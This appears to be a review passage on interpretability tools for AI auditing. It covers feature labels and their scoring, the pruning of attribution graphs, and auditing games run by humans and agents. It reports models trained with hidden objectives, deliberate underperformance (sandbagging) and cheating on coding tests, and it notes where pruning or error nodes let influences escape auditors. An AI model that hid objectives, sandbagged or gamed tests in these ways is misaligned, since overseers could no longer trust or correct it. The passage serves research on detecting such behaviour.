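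Researchers usually score a label by giving it to a second language model and testing what that model can predict from it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three such tests:

- In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection, it decides which texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it decides which tokens within a text do.

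The last two have scores from 0 to 1, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper also found that most of the variation in scores comes from how the labelling and scoring are set up, so 0.8 from one team may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a broader test. The labelling model receives examples that activate the feature weakly to strongly, plus some that don't activate it, and writes a label of at most 20 words. The scoring model then sorts 50 documents by how strongly each is predicted to activate the feature. This should catch a label that fits only the strongest examples. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite does both the labelling and the scoring, so an error that affects both could go unnoticed.

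These scores agree only moderately with people's judgements. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the rank correlation with human scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The study of feature sensitivity shows features that look perfectly interpretable but have low label scores. An auditor can use the scores to decide which labels to check first, but a high score doesn't prove that a label is correct.

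Labels can also be wrong because their makers look at what activates a feature and neglect how it affects the model's output. *FADE* (2025), which examines why descriptions turn out too broad or inaccurate, gives the example of a Gemma feature that affects words related to "trouble". Descriptions that mentioned this effect were a better match for what the feature does to the output. For some features, even simple methods based on word counts or the words a feature promotes did better on this measure than Neuronpedia's labels.

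Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they still mislabelled several features that a model used for addition. They thought one responded to sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Plots of each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 showed what the features respond to much more clearly than text examples did. Such complete plots aren't possible for most features, such as those for refusing a request, because nobody can list every possible input.

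People rely heavily on titles when they recall charts, and auditors may rely on labels in the same way. But the experiments used the charts' real titles, so they did not measure how often readers notice a wrong title.

Unlike most chart titles, labels also affect what people find when they search. Auditors can search Neuronpedia by the meaning of the labels, so a bad label may keep a feature out of the results. If an auditor does open the feature's page, they may notice the mistake from the examples under the label. Designers should therefore keep some examples with every label, even if they make the page look more crowded.

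### Pruning an attribution graph

A dashboard describes one feature, but an auditor often wants to know how several features together produced an answer. Ameisen and colleagues draw this as a graph. They first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculations in part of the model. When they run a prompt, each active feature becomes a node, and each arrow shows how much one node adds to another:

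effect = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Other nodes represent the words of the prompt, the possible outputs, and whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce (errors). In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", given the N. The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer, "DAG".

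Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It converts the arrows into shares of each node's input, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and puts the shares in a table *A*. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from feature P and 30% from feature Q. P gets 20% of its input from feature R, and all other input comes from the prompt. R's influence on the output is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The three features have a total influence of 1.14, of which P and Q account for 88%. A rule that keeps the most influential features until they account for 80% of the total would drop R. If R represented the user's ethnicity, an auditor looking for its influence would not find it in the simplified graph.

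With the default settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one acronym prompt, where completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
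| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning a graph removes data, as a threshold on a saliency map does, so Tufte's advice to erase ink doesn't justify it. But pruning is hard to avoid, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret at once. A reasonable compromise would be to print the completeness score on the graph and let the auditor change the pruning threshold.

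They also combine related features into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. Combining them comes closer to removing redundant ink, though the features would not be interchangeable in another prompt. The researchers group features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed, and they acknowledge that grouping probably loses information. Their simplified diagrams leave out still more, including features they consider "boring" but necessary, and they chose not to measure how much those diagrams explain.

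Some of the graph's gaps exist before anyone prunes it. When the largest transcoder for the small test model replaced the calculations it imitates, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. The graphs correct for this with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

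The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, which controls what information moves between words. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Drawing the graph better would not add the missing information. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making these graphs, uses the same browser interface as the original work, so auditors who use it will probably face similar limits.

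### What human auditors did with these tools

The best-known test with human auditors is still Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which four teams had to find the single hidden objective behind a model's dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The three teams that succeeded could talk to the model, search its training data and browse features from a sparse autoencoder. The team that failed could only talk to the model, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of access than about display design.

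The tools' reliance on training data also limits what the exercise can show about interpretability. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tools that had helped auditors win this game did so by leading them from the odd behaviour to the data that caused it. In a real audit, such data might be very rare or not exist.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models to find out which were deliberately doing badly on tests. The paper warns that results from a single team can't provide a reliable detection rate.

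Studies of the interfaces themselves have not needed many teams because they ask easier questions. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 computer science students evaluate how well each part of its feature browser helped them and how usable the system was. An example in the paper shows why a browser needs a way to test features. Someone looking for superhero features finds a promising one nearby on the map, but it turns out to respond to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* let participants explore a model freely in individual two-hour sessions, looking for features linked to its mistakes. Free exploration is a good way to learn how people use a tool, but without planted faults and a plain version for comparison, it can't show how much the interface itself helps.

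### Who reads the displays now

Most recent comparisons of tools use AI agents instead of people, because agents can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025), an agent found a model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective.

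Later results are less encouraging for feature lists. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave their agent little benefit overall, even after another model had filtered out places where the active features had no common theme. In one set of runs, however, the agent identified a hidden bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts without the features and eight times with them. In an audit of another model, the features pointed to programming contests, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on coding tests. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same evidence.

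*Would this change your answer?* tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 could predict whether changing a prompt would change a weaker model's behaviour. Claude predicted no better with three tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder, than from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and its possible cause, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

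These experiments can show whether a tool supplies useful information, but not whether its colours or layout help people. An agent that receives features as text doesn't see the shading. According to the Anthropic project, agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

People can now read prose instead of feature lists. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuild is accurate. With these descriptions, an auditing agent found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared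 with less than 3% with only other tools.

The descriptions can be wrong because the reward depends on the rebuilt activation, not on whether each statement is true. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

The descriptions also use short paragraphs with bold headings, a style left over from the Claude-written summaries used at the start of training. The bold type is decoration. Because people easily over-trust some explanations, they might think a tidy paragraph is more reliable than a messy list of features, even if the list contains better evidence.

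Human auditors still read some of the evidence directly, but AI models increasingly choose or summarise what the auditors see. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concluded in late 2025 that people were still best at detection. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4, an agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, but a person had to review the many worrying transcripts this produced. Anthropic's researchers have since used the prose descriptions in their audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and they try to confirm findings by other methods before relying on them. These accounts give no figures for how the work is divided between people and models.

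*Would this change your answer?* recommends that audit reports separate findings anyone could make by reading the transcript from those only the interpretability tool revealed. A designer could do this with two colours or a line down the page. Either would add ink but would help readers judge how much the tool contributed to the verdict.
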